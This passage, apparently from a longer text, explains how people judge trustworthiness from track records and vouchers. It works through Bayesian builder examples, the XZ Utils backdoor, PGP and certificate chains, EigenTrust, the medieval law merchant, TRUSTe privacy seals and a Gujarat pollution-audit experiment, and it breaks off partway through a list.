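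Even a long record of clean kitchens would not settle whether Nina's builder would cheat on a job where cheating pays. Suppose that of every 100 builders, 70 are conscientious and never cheat, 20 are calculating and cheat whenever it pays, and 10 are impulsive and sometimes cheat even when it doesn't. A record of 100 clean kitchens rules out almost all of the impulsive builders but does not separate the other two groups, because neither cheats on kitchens. The chance that Nina's builder is conscientious rises from 70% to 70/90, or about 78%, and further clean kitchens will not raise it noticeably. On a job where cheating pays, the odds that the builder will be honest are 70 to 20, so she should risk no more than 3.5 times what she stands to gain, compared with 101 times for one more kitchen.

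Nina can even create the temptation herself by trusting the record as far as the arithmetic allows. Suppose each job is worth 1 to her and 1 to the builder, and the builder pockets whatever she loses. After nine clean jobs, an estimate from a flat start lets her risk ten times her gain, so she hands over 10. The builder would gain 10 by keeping it and would lose 9. Nina's estimate was sound for jobs like the earlier ones, but handing over 10 makes the next job different from them.

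### The XZ Utils backdoor

A trustee can also plan for this from the start, doing good work to reach a position where the gain from one bad act outweighs the effort of all that work. The attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, is a well-documented case that seems to fit this pattern.

One man, Lasse Collin, had looked after the program for many years and described it as an unpaid hobby project. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the project's mailing list. Tan then sent more changes, which seem fine even in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction from the project's emails and records. Collin started accepting Tan's changes early in 2022. Tan also reviewed other people's code. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, later examined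 these reviews and judged them reasonable even where the code was fairly complicated.

In April 2022, an account in the name of Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was taking too long over one of Tan's contributions. In May, another account, in the name of Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, and that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of his programs. A week later, Collin wrote that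 Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that the email addresses of many of those who pressed Collin appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people believe that someone created the accounts to bully Collin and then abandoned them. But Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between Tan and the other accounts.

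It is also hard to say how much the pressure achieved. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that it worked. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan about a month after Kumar's first complaint, but before the harshest messages. He gave Tan's help as a reason. The useful work probably made Tan the obvious candidate, and the complaints probably made Collin feel he had to choose someone soon.

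By the end of 2022, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan also set up the project's new home on the code-hosting site GitHub, and during 2023 took over most of the routine maintenance, including releases and announcements. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translations rather than code. They suspect that Tan produced the translations with automatic tools and did not know the languages. This work kept Tan steadily involved in the project and attracted little scrutiny. It was also poor evidence about whether Tan should control what the project released to users. Part of the failure was therefore the same mistake Nina risks when she judges an electrician by her cupboards.

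In February 2024, Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines. Tan then wrote to people at Linux distributions, the projects that package and supply complete Linux systems, and urged them to adopt the release. In March, accounts with no other trace on the internet again appeared in support, this time pressing the Debian distribution to take the newest version.

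Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on a database and had no part in XZ Utils, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring a very small difference in speed and needed an otherwise idle machine, but a program for remote logins kept using more processing power than it should have. He told NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024) that he was annoyed at first, because he had been trying to do something else. He noticed a half-second delay in logging in only later, when it helped him tell whether the backdoor was active, he explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), correcting a popular story that the delay had first made him suspicious. He didn't initially suspect an attack, and for a while he thought the fault lay with Debian.

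Freund alerted the distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and the public a day later. The release had reached only test versions of the main distributions, and as far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody ever used the backdoor. Freund said that everyone had been "unreasonably lucky". Tan's record had not helped him find the backdoor. Collin then had to recheck nearly three years of changes.

That record was excellent almost to the end. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Tan wrote more than 500 contributions across several projects. In XZ Utils, Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious ones, all from 2024. If Collin had counted only 300 clean contributions before then, starting from a flat prior, he would have estimated a 99.7% chance that the next one was sound, with an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.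 Neither figure would have meant much, because the contributions were not independent. If Tan always meant to attack, whether each one was sound depended on a single decision about when to attack, just as the builder's bathrooms depended on a few batches of adhesive.

Nobody has publicly established who Tan was or when the plan began. The apparently fake accounts of 2022 make an early plan much more likely than a genuine volunteer who later turned malicious or someone else taking over the account. Freund thought that the attack had taken years of work and was too elaborate for one person. In any of these cases, the record Collin could see in 2023 was that of a good colleague, so the timing would have made little difference to him.

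### What a careful truster can avoid

Carelessness explains some of these failures. Nina hires an electrician on the strength of her kitchens when she could ask for examples of wiring. If there were none, she would know that the record didn't cover the job. She can also notice when a deposit is worth far more to the builder than the work that might follow, and refuse to pay so much at once. Refusing protects her, but it doesn't tell her whether the builder is honest. If the builder is one of the 70 conscientious ones and can't start without the deposit, both women lose a good job because of what the other 20 might have done.

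Caution gives people less protection when they deal with newcomers. Paul can protect himself by refusing to hire anyone with a new name. But if every client does this, no honest beginner ever gets a record, and if clients give new names the benefit of the doubt, cheating becomes worthwhile. Friedman and Resnick's theorem applies however clever the players are, so as long as names are free and everyone acts from self-interest, more caution can change who bears the loss but can't eliminate it. To do that, a community has to change the conditions, for example by charging for names or issuing only one to each person.

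Collin's case is harder to judge. He missed at least one warning sign, though it is much clearer in hindsight. Freund advises maintainers to be wary when people use guilt to make them give up control, but he adds that angry, guilt-inducing messages are an everyday part of the job. Collin did keep some control. Under his username, Larhzu (2024), he stated in *xz backdoor* that only he had access to the project's original website and code store, and that Tan had access only to what was on GitHub. This did not prevent the attack, because Tan could make and sign releases. *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (Lucas, 2024) quotes a message in which the programmer Russ Allbery pointed out that Collin had done exactly what people advise an overworked maintainer to do, by finding someone to share the work instead of holding everything up until he could check it all himself.

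More suspicion about Tan's record would not have helped much. Przymus and Durieux identify a few patterns that look odd in retrospect, such as the amount of time Tan gave to the project, but an enthusiastic and able volunteer would often have shown them too. A patient attacker can do whatever an honest contributor would do until the day of the attack. The record is then equally probable whether the contributor is honest or an attacker, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between the two.

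Collin could have done more only by relying less on the record, for instance by having a second person check each release before publication. Part of the backdoor was in the published package but not in the public code, so comparing the two might have exposed it, although they often differ for innocent reasons. A project with one tired volunteer can rarely manage such checks, and Przymus and Durieux warn that too much scrutiny drives away contributors the project needs. Freund did not think anyone could prevent such attacks with certainty, but he noted that only a few projects, perhaps ten in this case, would have given an attacker access to so many machines, and that people had caught several other attempts earlier.

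## How vouching carries trust to strangers

An honest beginner has no finished jobs to show Paul, but she may have a licence or a letter from the builder who trained her. How much either should raise his confidence depends on who else the licensing body or the builder would have endorsed.

Call a builder good if she will do Paul's job properly and bad if she won't, and let p be the probability that she is good before Paul hears from the voucher. Suppose the voucher endorses a fraction t of good builders and a fraction f of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an endorsed builder is good is

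pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

With p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this comes to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the voucher also endorses 90% of bad builders, it comes to 0.45/0.90, or 0.5, which is what Paul believed already. The endorsement is then no evidence, because good and bad builders are equally likely to get it.

The endorsement multiplies the odds that the builder is good by t/f, which is 4.5 here. If Paul starts from even odds, he can then risk up to 4.5 times what he stands to gain. Nina, starting from a flat prior, could risk about that much after three or four clean jobs. In the town with 50 cheats, the odds for a builder with a new name were 2 to 1, and the same endorsement would raise them to 9 to 1. So a licence can undo much of the harm that cheats do to honest beginners, as long as the cheats can't easily get a licence under each new name.

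Paul can also learn from a missing endorsement. If 10% of good builders and 80% of bad ones fail when they apply for the licence, then learning that the builder applied and failed lowers the probability that she is good from 50% to 11%. A stricter voucher might endorse 30% of good builders and 2% of bad ones. That endorsement would raise the probability to 94%, but a refusal would lower it only to 42%, because this voucher turns most good builders away too.

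Vouchers seldom publish t and f, but Paul may be able to find out what share of applicants pass. If half the applicants are bad and the board passes 98% of all applicants, it must pass at least 96% of the bad ones, so its licence is almost no evidence that its holder is good.

### What the voucher stands to lose

A voucher who loses something when the trustee fails has a reason to keep f low. Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982) describes three kinds of intermediary, who have different things to lose: advisers, guarantors and entrepreneurs.

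His example of an adviser is a farmer's neighbour. The farmer's hay baler had broken and rain was coming, so the neighbour asked for help from another farmer, who had never met the first. The second farmer baled the whole field for the price of his fuel, presumably expecting help in return some day. He was relying on the neighbour's judgement. If the favour had been wasted, the neighbour would have lost only his standing as a judge of people.

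A guarantor can lose money if the person it vouches for defaults. One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London merchant bank Hambros. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The Hambros manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, which confirmed within three minutes that the money was available to the yard, though nobody had signed anything. If the shipowner had defaulted, Hambros would still have had to repay the Amsterdam bank.

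The two cases call for different kinds of trust. The second farmer had to believe that the neighbour was a good judge, and he still bore the risk himself. The Amsterdam bank only had to believe that Hambros was able and willing to pay, so it didn't need an opinion of the shipowner. In Coleman's terms, the bank trusted Hambros's capability and integrity rather than its judgement.

A guarantee is also evidence of what the guarantor believes. Suppose a firm charges 1 to guarantee a builder's work and pays out 10 if she fails. The firm makes money on average only if her chance of failing is below 10%, so if it offers the guarantee at that price, it probably thinks her chance is that low. Paul can't draw the same conclusion from an adviser's praise, especially if he is unlikely to ask that adviser again.

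An entrepreneur gathers the trust of several people and entrusts their combined resources to others. Coleman's examples include investment banks and the US congressional leaders Sam Rayburn and Lyndon Johnson, who collected colleagues' votes for bills that few of them cared about. The bills' backers then owed the leaders a favour. Coleman doesn't specify what an entrepreneur loses if the trustee fails. If a bill's backers broke their promises, the leader would presumably still owe his colleagues for their votes and find votes harder to collect next time. An investment bank may have less at stake, since its clients can bear most of the loss.

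### Chains of vouchers

The voucher may be a stranger too. Coleman points out that the Hambros story can be read as a chain of three links, in which the Amsterdam bank trusted the Hambros directors, the directors trusted their manager, and the manager trusted the shipowner. In an *endorsement chain* like this, each voucher vouches for the next, and the last vouches for the trustee. The chain starts with a *trust anchor*, a voucher whom the truster accepts without anyone else's word.

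Suppose Paul's anchor is his sister. She recommends a surveyor as a good judge of tradespeople, the surveyor recommends a retired builder as a good judge of builders, and the retired builder endorses the woman Paul wants to hire. If the retired builder is a good judge, he endorses 90% of good builders and 20% of bad ones, as before. If he isn't, he endorses 90% of both. Each recommendation of a judge has an 80% chance of being right, and one wrong recommendation makes everything after it unreliable.

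The chance that the retired builder is a good judge is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Since he may be a good or a bad judge, the share of bad builders he endorses is 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9, or about 45%. If p = 0.5, his endorsement raises the probability that the new builder is good to 0.67, compared with 0.82 if Paul had known that the retired builder was a good judge.

| Endorsements in the chain | Chance that the last voucher is a good judge | Probability that the builder is good | Most that Paul should risk, as a multiple of his gain |
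|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 73% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64% | 67% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 13% | 53% | 1.1 |

The probability falls towards the 50% Paul started with, not towards zero, because a worthless endorsement gives him no reason to think badly of the builder. It could fall below 50% if bad judges tended to favour bad builders.

The 80% may well be too high, because every endorsement in the chain except the last is about someone's judgement rather than their building work. Someone can do excellent work without being good at recommending others. A fine tiler may recommend a poor plumber because she never sees plumbing work, or because he is her cousin. Paul's sister has an even harder task, since she has to judge how well the surveyor can tell whose recommendations to trust. She may have seen him choose a few tradespeople, but she has probably never seen him choose an adviser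 and then found out how the advice worked out.

### PGP, certificate authorities and EigenTrust

Computer scientists have had to specify whom to trust without an endorsement and how to combine endorsements. Much of this work concerns encryption. To send Nina a message that only she can read, a stranger needs her public key, a long number that she publishes, but an impostor could publish a different key under her name. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or website. It vouches only for identity, so a swindler can hold a genuine one.

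In 1992 Phil Zimmermann proposed a "web of trust" for his encryption program PGP. Users sign the keys of people whose identity they have checked, often at key-signing parties. Each user also decides whom to trust as an introducer, fully or partly, so a user can accept that a key is Nina's without trusting her to vouch for other people's keys. A user might accept a new key if one fully trusted introducer or three partly trusted ones have signed it, and can make the rule stricter or looser.

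The web suits people who want to choose their own trust anchors, but it spreads slowly. New users have to find people willing to meet them and sign their keys, which is hard in remote places, and a signature from another newcomer helps very little. Short chains of acquaintances link most people, but a user must be able to trust everyone along the chain to check identities honestly and carefully. The largest set of keys in which a chain of signatures runs from every key to every other grew from about 18,000 in early 2003 to about 62,000 at the start of 2018, then shrank to about 57,500 by May 2019.

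Certificate authorities are organisations that sign certificates for websites. One authority may sign another's certificate, forming a chain that ends at a "root", which signs its own. Web browsers and email programs commonly come with more than a hundred roots already installed. The software's makers choose these roots, and most users never look at the list. A website needs only one unbroken chain to any of them. A shop can therefore prove its identity to people all over the world on the day it opens, but every user depends on the dozens of organisations behind those roots, most of which few users could name.

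In 2003, Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, where members could pass off fake or infected files as real ones. Each member scores every other member by the number of good downloads she has had from them minus the number of bad ones. She sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that her ratings add up to 1 and she can't gain influence by handing out enormous scores. The algorithm starts everyone with equal trust, then repeatedly passes each member's trust to others in proportion to her ratings until the amounts settle.

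Suppose Ann divides her rating equally between Ben and Cara, Ben gives all of his to Cara, and Cara gives all of hers to Ann. Each starts with one third of the total trust and passes it on in these proportions every round. After one round Ann has a third, Ben a sixth and Cara a half, and after many rounds they have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Ann ends up as trusted as Cara, although only Cara rates her, because Cara is highly trusted and gives Ann her whole rating.

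| | Who chooses the anchors | How endorsements combine | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Each user | One full introducer or several partial ones | Signatures from people whom others already trust |
| Certificate authorities | The makers of browsers and other software | One unbroken chain to any root | A certificate from one authority |
| EigenTrust, basic form | Nobody, since all members start equal | Ratings count in proportion to the rater's own score | Good dealings with members whom others trust |

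A fuller version of EigenTrust gives permanent extra weight to a few members chosen in advance. In either version, a member whose files are good gains influence over everyone else's scores, on the assumption that she also rates others honestly. PGP users don't have to make that assumption. EigenTrust also works only for members who have already dealt with someone. It can introduce Paul to a stranger with a long history, but a beginner scores zero, just as a known cheat does.

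*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called RepuLink. It keeps endorsements separate from ratings of actual dealings, and a newcomer starts with a score proportional to the scores of her endorsers. If she behaves badly, her endorsers lose some of their reputation, and so do the people who endorsed them, though less at each step, so endorsers have more to lose. Wu and Konstantinidis report that RepuLink outperformed five other trust models on real data.

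An endorser in RepuLink has a fixed amount of support to divide, so endorsing a hundred people helps each of them much less than endorsing one. This discourages people from endorsing everybody, but it also weakens the endorsements of someone who knows a hundred good builders. Penalties are divided in the same way, so they depend on the proportion of an endorser's choices that are bad. An endorser with ten equally bad choices among a hundred loses about as much as one with a single bad choice among ten.

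### When a second voucher adds nothing

A PGP user who accepts three partly trusted introducers in place of a fully trusted one assumes that the three checked the key separately. If each signature triples the odds that the key is genuine, three independent signatures multiply them by 27. If two of the signers copied the first, the three signatures together only triple the odds.

Goldman proved the general point for experts who agree about a claim. Let the claim be that the builder is good, and let X and Y be two people who endorse her. Together, their endorsements multiply the odds by

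When X and Y both endorse a stranger, the odds that the stranger is good are multiplied by [P(X endorses, if good) / P(X endorses, if bad)] × [P(Y endorses, if X does and good) / P(Y endorses, if X does and bad)]. The second ratio measures how much Y's endorsement adds once X's is known.

The first fraction is what Paul gets from X alone, so anything Y adds has to come from the second. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1. It also equals 1 if Y repeats only 80% of X's endorsements, chosen without regard to whether the builder is any good, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds nothing even if Y is right as often as X, and a thousand more reflectors would add nothing either.

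With the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.2, X's endorsement alone raises the probability that the builder is good from 50% to 82%. Adding the endorsement of a second voucher who has the same rates and judges independently would raise it to 95%. Suppose instead that Y hears X's opinion first, then looks at the builder's work, and endorses 95% of the good builders X endorses and 60% of the bad ones. The two endorsements together would then raise the probability to 88%. So Y can listen to X and still be useful, provided Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes. Goldman gives the example of an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague had missed, and agrees only after answering them.

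When Paul knows nothing about how the vouchers reached their views, he has to decide how much independence to assume. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat opinions as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even when they don't influence each other. This seems right about builders in a small town, who trained under the same few people and hear the same gossip. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent judges can outweigh a larger group that mostly follows its leaders. If the followers chose their leader after checking his results, their choice might give Paul some evidence about the leader, but it would count only once, however often they repeated his opinions.

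Coleman describes what can happen when people overlook this. In the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, professors had little direct contact with graduate students but talked about them a great deal. One professor would form a good opinion of a student, a second would adopt it, and a third would adopt it from the second. The first would then hear the third's praise, which seemed independent, and become still more confident. The student's reputation rose quickly, then collapsed when a professor saw some disappointing work. Coleman's account is an anecdote without figures, but the mechanism is the one in Goldman's proof, with the opinion passed back to the professor who first held it.

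### The law merchant

Most of the vouchers so far have offered opinions, but a voucher can also collect complaints, check them, and tell anyone who asks whether a trader has any against him. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how this could keep strangers honest with no state to enforce contracts. It uses the medieval "law merchant", commercial law administered by merchants' own judges, at the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant places met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

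In their model, no two merchants ever trade twice, and neither can see how the other has behaved before. Left to themselves, all of them cheat. If everyone knew everyone's history, merchants could refuse to deal with cheats, but in a large community it would cost too much to keep everyone informed. The judge makes this much cheaper. A trade goes through the following steps:

1. Each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
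2. They trade, each honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated may appeal to the judge at a cost, C, but only if he paid for the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is sound, the judge awards damages, which the cheat may pay or refuse to pay.
5. The judge records any judgment that remains unpaid.

If a merchant leaves a judgment unpaid, nobody will deal honestly with him again, so he is willing to pay even though nobody can force him to. The prospect of damages gives victims a reason to report cheats even after their money is gone. Only merchants who made a query can appeal, so each has a selfish reason to check his partner's standing, and his checking also protects everyone else.

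The damages have to be the right size. Let an honest trade earn each merchant 1 before the fee, let g be the extra gain from cheating, and let d be the value of a unit of profit in the next trade relative to one now. Future trade is then worth d(1 − Q)/(1 − d) to a merchant, which is the earlier formula for what a builder stands to lose, with v = 1 − Q. The system works if

g ≤ cost to the cheat of paying the damages ≤ d(1 − Q)/(1 − d),

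and if the victim receives at least C. If paying costs less than g, merchants will cheat and pay. If it costs more than future trade is worth, they will cheat and leave.

In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, so the gain from cheating, g, is 6. A query costs one third, an appeal costs 3, half of any damages paid is lost before reaching the victim, and the discount factor, d, is 0.9. Future trade is therefore worth 0.9 × (2/3) / 0.1, or 6. Damages of 6 exactly cancel the cheat's gain and leave the victim with 3, just enough to cover the appeal. Honest trade is barely possible, even though cheating pays seven times as much. As long as the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for appeals or damages, and the only running cost is the query fee.

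The account is much weaker as history. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the same cases. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the fairs did not have to make queries, and say that control over who could enter served the same purpose. The model still explains how a voucher with no power to punish could make boycotts work. But the fairs are poor evidence that such a voucher was enough in practice, since a merchant who feared prison had another reason to pay.

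### Wide reach, little detail

Vouching can lead someone to trust a trustee when they have met neither her nor anyone who has dealt with her, even before her first job. Nina needed years to build up her knowledge of one builder, and nobody else can use it directly. The licensing board examines a builder once, and any number of clients can then rely on the result. Vouching can also be quick, as when Hambros arranged £200,000 of credit for its client in a few minutes.

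These advantages come partly from leaving out detail. The judge at the fair only has to report whether a merchant has an unpaid judgment, and Milgrom and colleagues count this simplicity as one reason the system is cheap. But a merchant who cheated ten times and paid every judgment would have the same clean standing as one who never cheated. Similarly, Paul learns from the licence that the builder passed an examination, but not whether she returns calls or how she reacts when a pipe leaks. A long letter from the family with the bathroom could tell him more, but he could hardly collect and weigh such letters for every builder in town.

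### Who vouches for the voucher?

When Paul relies on the board, he may ask why he should trust it. If a ministry supervises the board, he can ask the same about the ministry. He can't follow this chain forever, and if the ministry's confidence rests on the board's own reports, the chain is circular. At some point, he has to trust a body without relying on another to vouch for it.

Adding supervisors may not help. Shapiro argues that the arrangements societies use to protect trust in strangers, such as entry restrictions, policing and insurance-like schemes, increase the opportunities for abuse.

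The voucher's own interests may keep him honest. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false judgment against an innocent merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. In their solution, every merchant expects that anyone who pays once will have to keep paying, so he refuses and stays away for that round. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

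This works only if honest trade is valuable enough. In the example above, a merchant who refuses to pay the bribe keeps future trade worth 6. If he pays, he has no future honest trade to protect, so he may as well cheat at once, which earns him 7 minus the bribe and the query fee of one third. He would pay any bribe below two thirds, so the judge could profit from extortion. If cheating earned only 6, he would refuse. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment, because both would gain.

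Goldman offers a different way to end the regress, by resting chains on experts whose records laypeople have checked. People trained by such experts plausibly have similar knowledge, and the experts' assessments of people they didn't train deserve some weight too. A few checked records can thus support trust in many people whose records nobody has checked. Goldman doesn't claim that this settles every case. Some experts teach better or certify more strictly than others, so a truster also needs to know something about the training.

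The weak point is still the inference from someone's own good work to the reliability of their endorsements. A surgeon's results with patients can show that she operates well, but not that she can tell which of her students will. To judge that, Paul would need to check how the people she endorsed turned out. He can do this on a small scale with his sister. If she has recommended twelve tradespeople to him and eleven did good work, he can count those recommendations as Nina counts jobs. From a flat start, the chance that her next recommendation is good is 12/14, or about 86%, and he doesn't need separate estimates of t and f. This figure applies only to recommendations like the earlier ones, so it is a much better guide to a tiler she has used herself than to a surveyor whose advice she has never tested.

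## Why vouching fails in a new relation

Paul can judge his sister's recommendations because he has followed a dozen of them and seen the results. If he moves to another country and its licensing board endorses a builder, he can't judge the endorsement in the same way. He has no history with either the board or the builder, and he may not know anyone who has relied on the board's endorsements.

### Levy's reply to Goldman

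Goldman meant his five kinds of evidence, from experts' arguments to their track records, to help novices who don't already know whom to trust. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that these novices can't use the evidence well because they lack the expertise it requires.

Levy accepts that the evidence is relevant but thinks that a determined opponent can match most of it. Goldman had warned that a smooth debater may be wrong and that agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough. Levy adds that scientists routinely and properly rely on one another, and that how much reliance is too much differs from field to field. Impressive credentials turn up on both sides of long disputes, and so do financial interests, since honest scientists need grants too. Even a mechanic's record can be hard to judge, because a driver can tell that her new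 brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question outside her own field by her own reading of the evidence. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and a novice who decides between rival experts is doing the same thing with less training. Levy argues that in practice people extend trust they already have. Paul believes the licensing board because he trusts the government that set it up, while a neighbour who distrusts the government distrusts the board. Both respond sensibly to credentials, but if Paul's trust in the government is misplaced, checking more credentials won't correct it.

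Goldman's view holds up better for builders than for climate science. Levy draws most of his examples from public disputes that have lasted for years, often because one side works hard to look credible. He says himself that disputes tend not to persist when the records are easy to read, so his examples are unusually hard. He grants that a driver can sensibly choose between two mechanics by their record of repairs, and most of Paul's choices are closer to that. Goldman also never claimed that novices can always tell, and evidence that only doubles the odds is still useful. When a repair visibly works, Paul has a reason for trust that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

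Levy's objection is strongest where results are slow or disputed and the novice has no institution he already trusts. In those cases, Levy would change novices' surroundings so that reliable sources are also the ones that stand out, because he doesn't think better advice would help much. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that grew up when buyers no longer knew sellers personally. If nearly every licensing board were honest and competent, Paul would do well to trust one he knew nothing about. Better incentives could make boards that reliable, but Paul would still have to learn from someone that they had.

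### What a web certificate covers

A truster can also rely on a sound voucher but misunderstand what it is vouching for. Suppose Paul follows a link to a thief's copy of his bank's website, at an address with one letter changed, and the site has a valid certificate. The thief got the certificate by putting a particular file on the site, as a certificate authority had told him to do, which proved that he controlled the address. The authority made no mistake. Paul's browser is connected to that address, and the encryption keeps third parties from reading his password on the way. But the certificate doesn't show that the address belongs to his bank, and the thief receives any password Paul enters.

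The nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt has issued such certificates for free since late 2015. By early 2021, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found that more than four fifths of phishing sites used encrypted connections. At that rate, even if every honest site had a certificate, having one would multiply the odds that a site is honest by at most 1.25. Browsers had long marked sites with certificates with a padlock, but only 11% of participants in a 2021 Google study knew exactly what it meant. Google removed the padlock from the address bar of desktop Chrome in 2023.

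More expensive certificates also name the company behind a site. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a certificate in that name. The well-known payments company of the same name is registered in another state. The certificate was accurate, but a customer who saw the name would probably have thought it meant the payments company.

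Giving the authorities better incentives to check who controls an address would not solve this problem. Paul needs to know what the certificate covers, or he needs a voucher who checks whether the site's owner is honest, which is slower and more expensive.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe came closer to vouching for conduct. It sold websites a seal to show that they met its privacy standards, for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He used data on about half a million popular sites from the company SiteAdvisor, whose programs gave a fresh email address to each web form they found and counted the junk mail that followed. The programs also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

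| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without one | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 without the TRUSTe seal and 17 to 1 with it, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less if it had the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had web forms. He argues that untrustworthy sites were especially keen to get a seal, and that TRUSTe gave them one because it relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe also had little short-run reason to be stricter, since it earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. It decided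 that none of the 3,416 user complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that carried it in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit while users were slow to notice the decline. This evidence is weaker, because he judged past members by how their sites behaved when he did the study.

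TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that it turned away 12% of applicants on average and required changes from every site it certified. It said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme, and that another had never been certified but was on the public list by mistake. A reader commented below the reply that TRUSTe had for years dismissed complaints about members' software as outside the seal's scope, without explaining that scope on its website.

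The dispute is therefore partly about scope. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges that SiteAdvisor penalised things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending registered users hundreds of emails a week. He defends the measure by arguing that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. The measure seems a fair test of what the seal was worth to users, but a less fair one of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

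According to the US Federal Trade Commission (2015), TRUSTe failed to carry out more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recertification.

It is less clear how many people the seal misled. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (2004), studied how people came to trust an unfamiliar legal-advice website. A noticeable TRUSTe seal had no significant effect on trust, although advertising the business's good reputation increased it. But hundreds of companies renewed their seals year after year, and Edelman points out that they could easily test whether a seal brought in customers by showing it to only some visitors.

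Sites paid for the BBBOnLine seal too, so payment by the trustee doesn't always make a voucher useless. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result rests on only three bad sites, though, and could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, its members looked slightly worse than other sites, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The vetting was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals before it stopped taking new applicants.

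### The Gujarat experiment

Edelman's comparison can't show how much the source of payment mattered, because sites chose whether to apply for a seal. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to isolating that effect. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

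Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably leaving out some of the measurements.

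The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them kept the old system, and 233 plants chosen at random had a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
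3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
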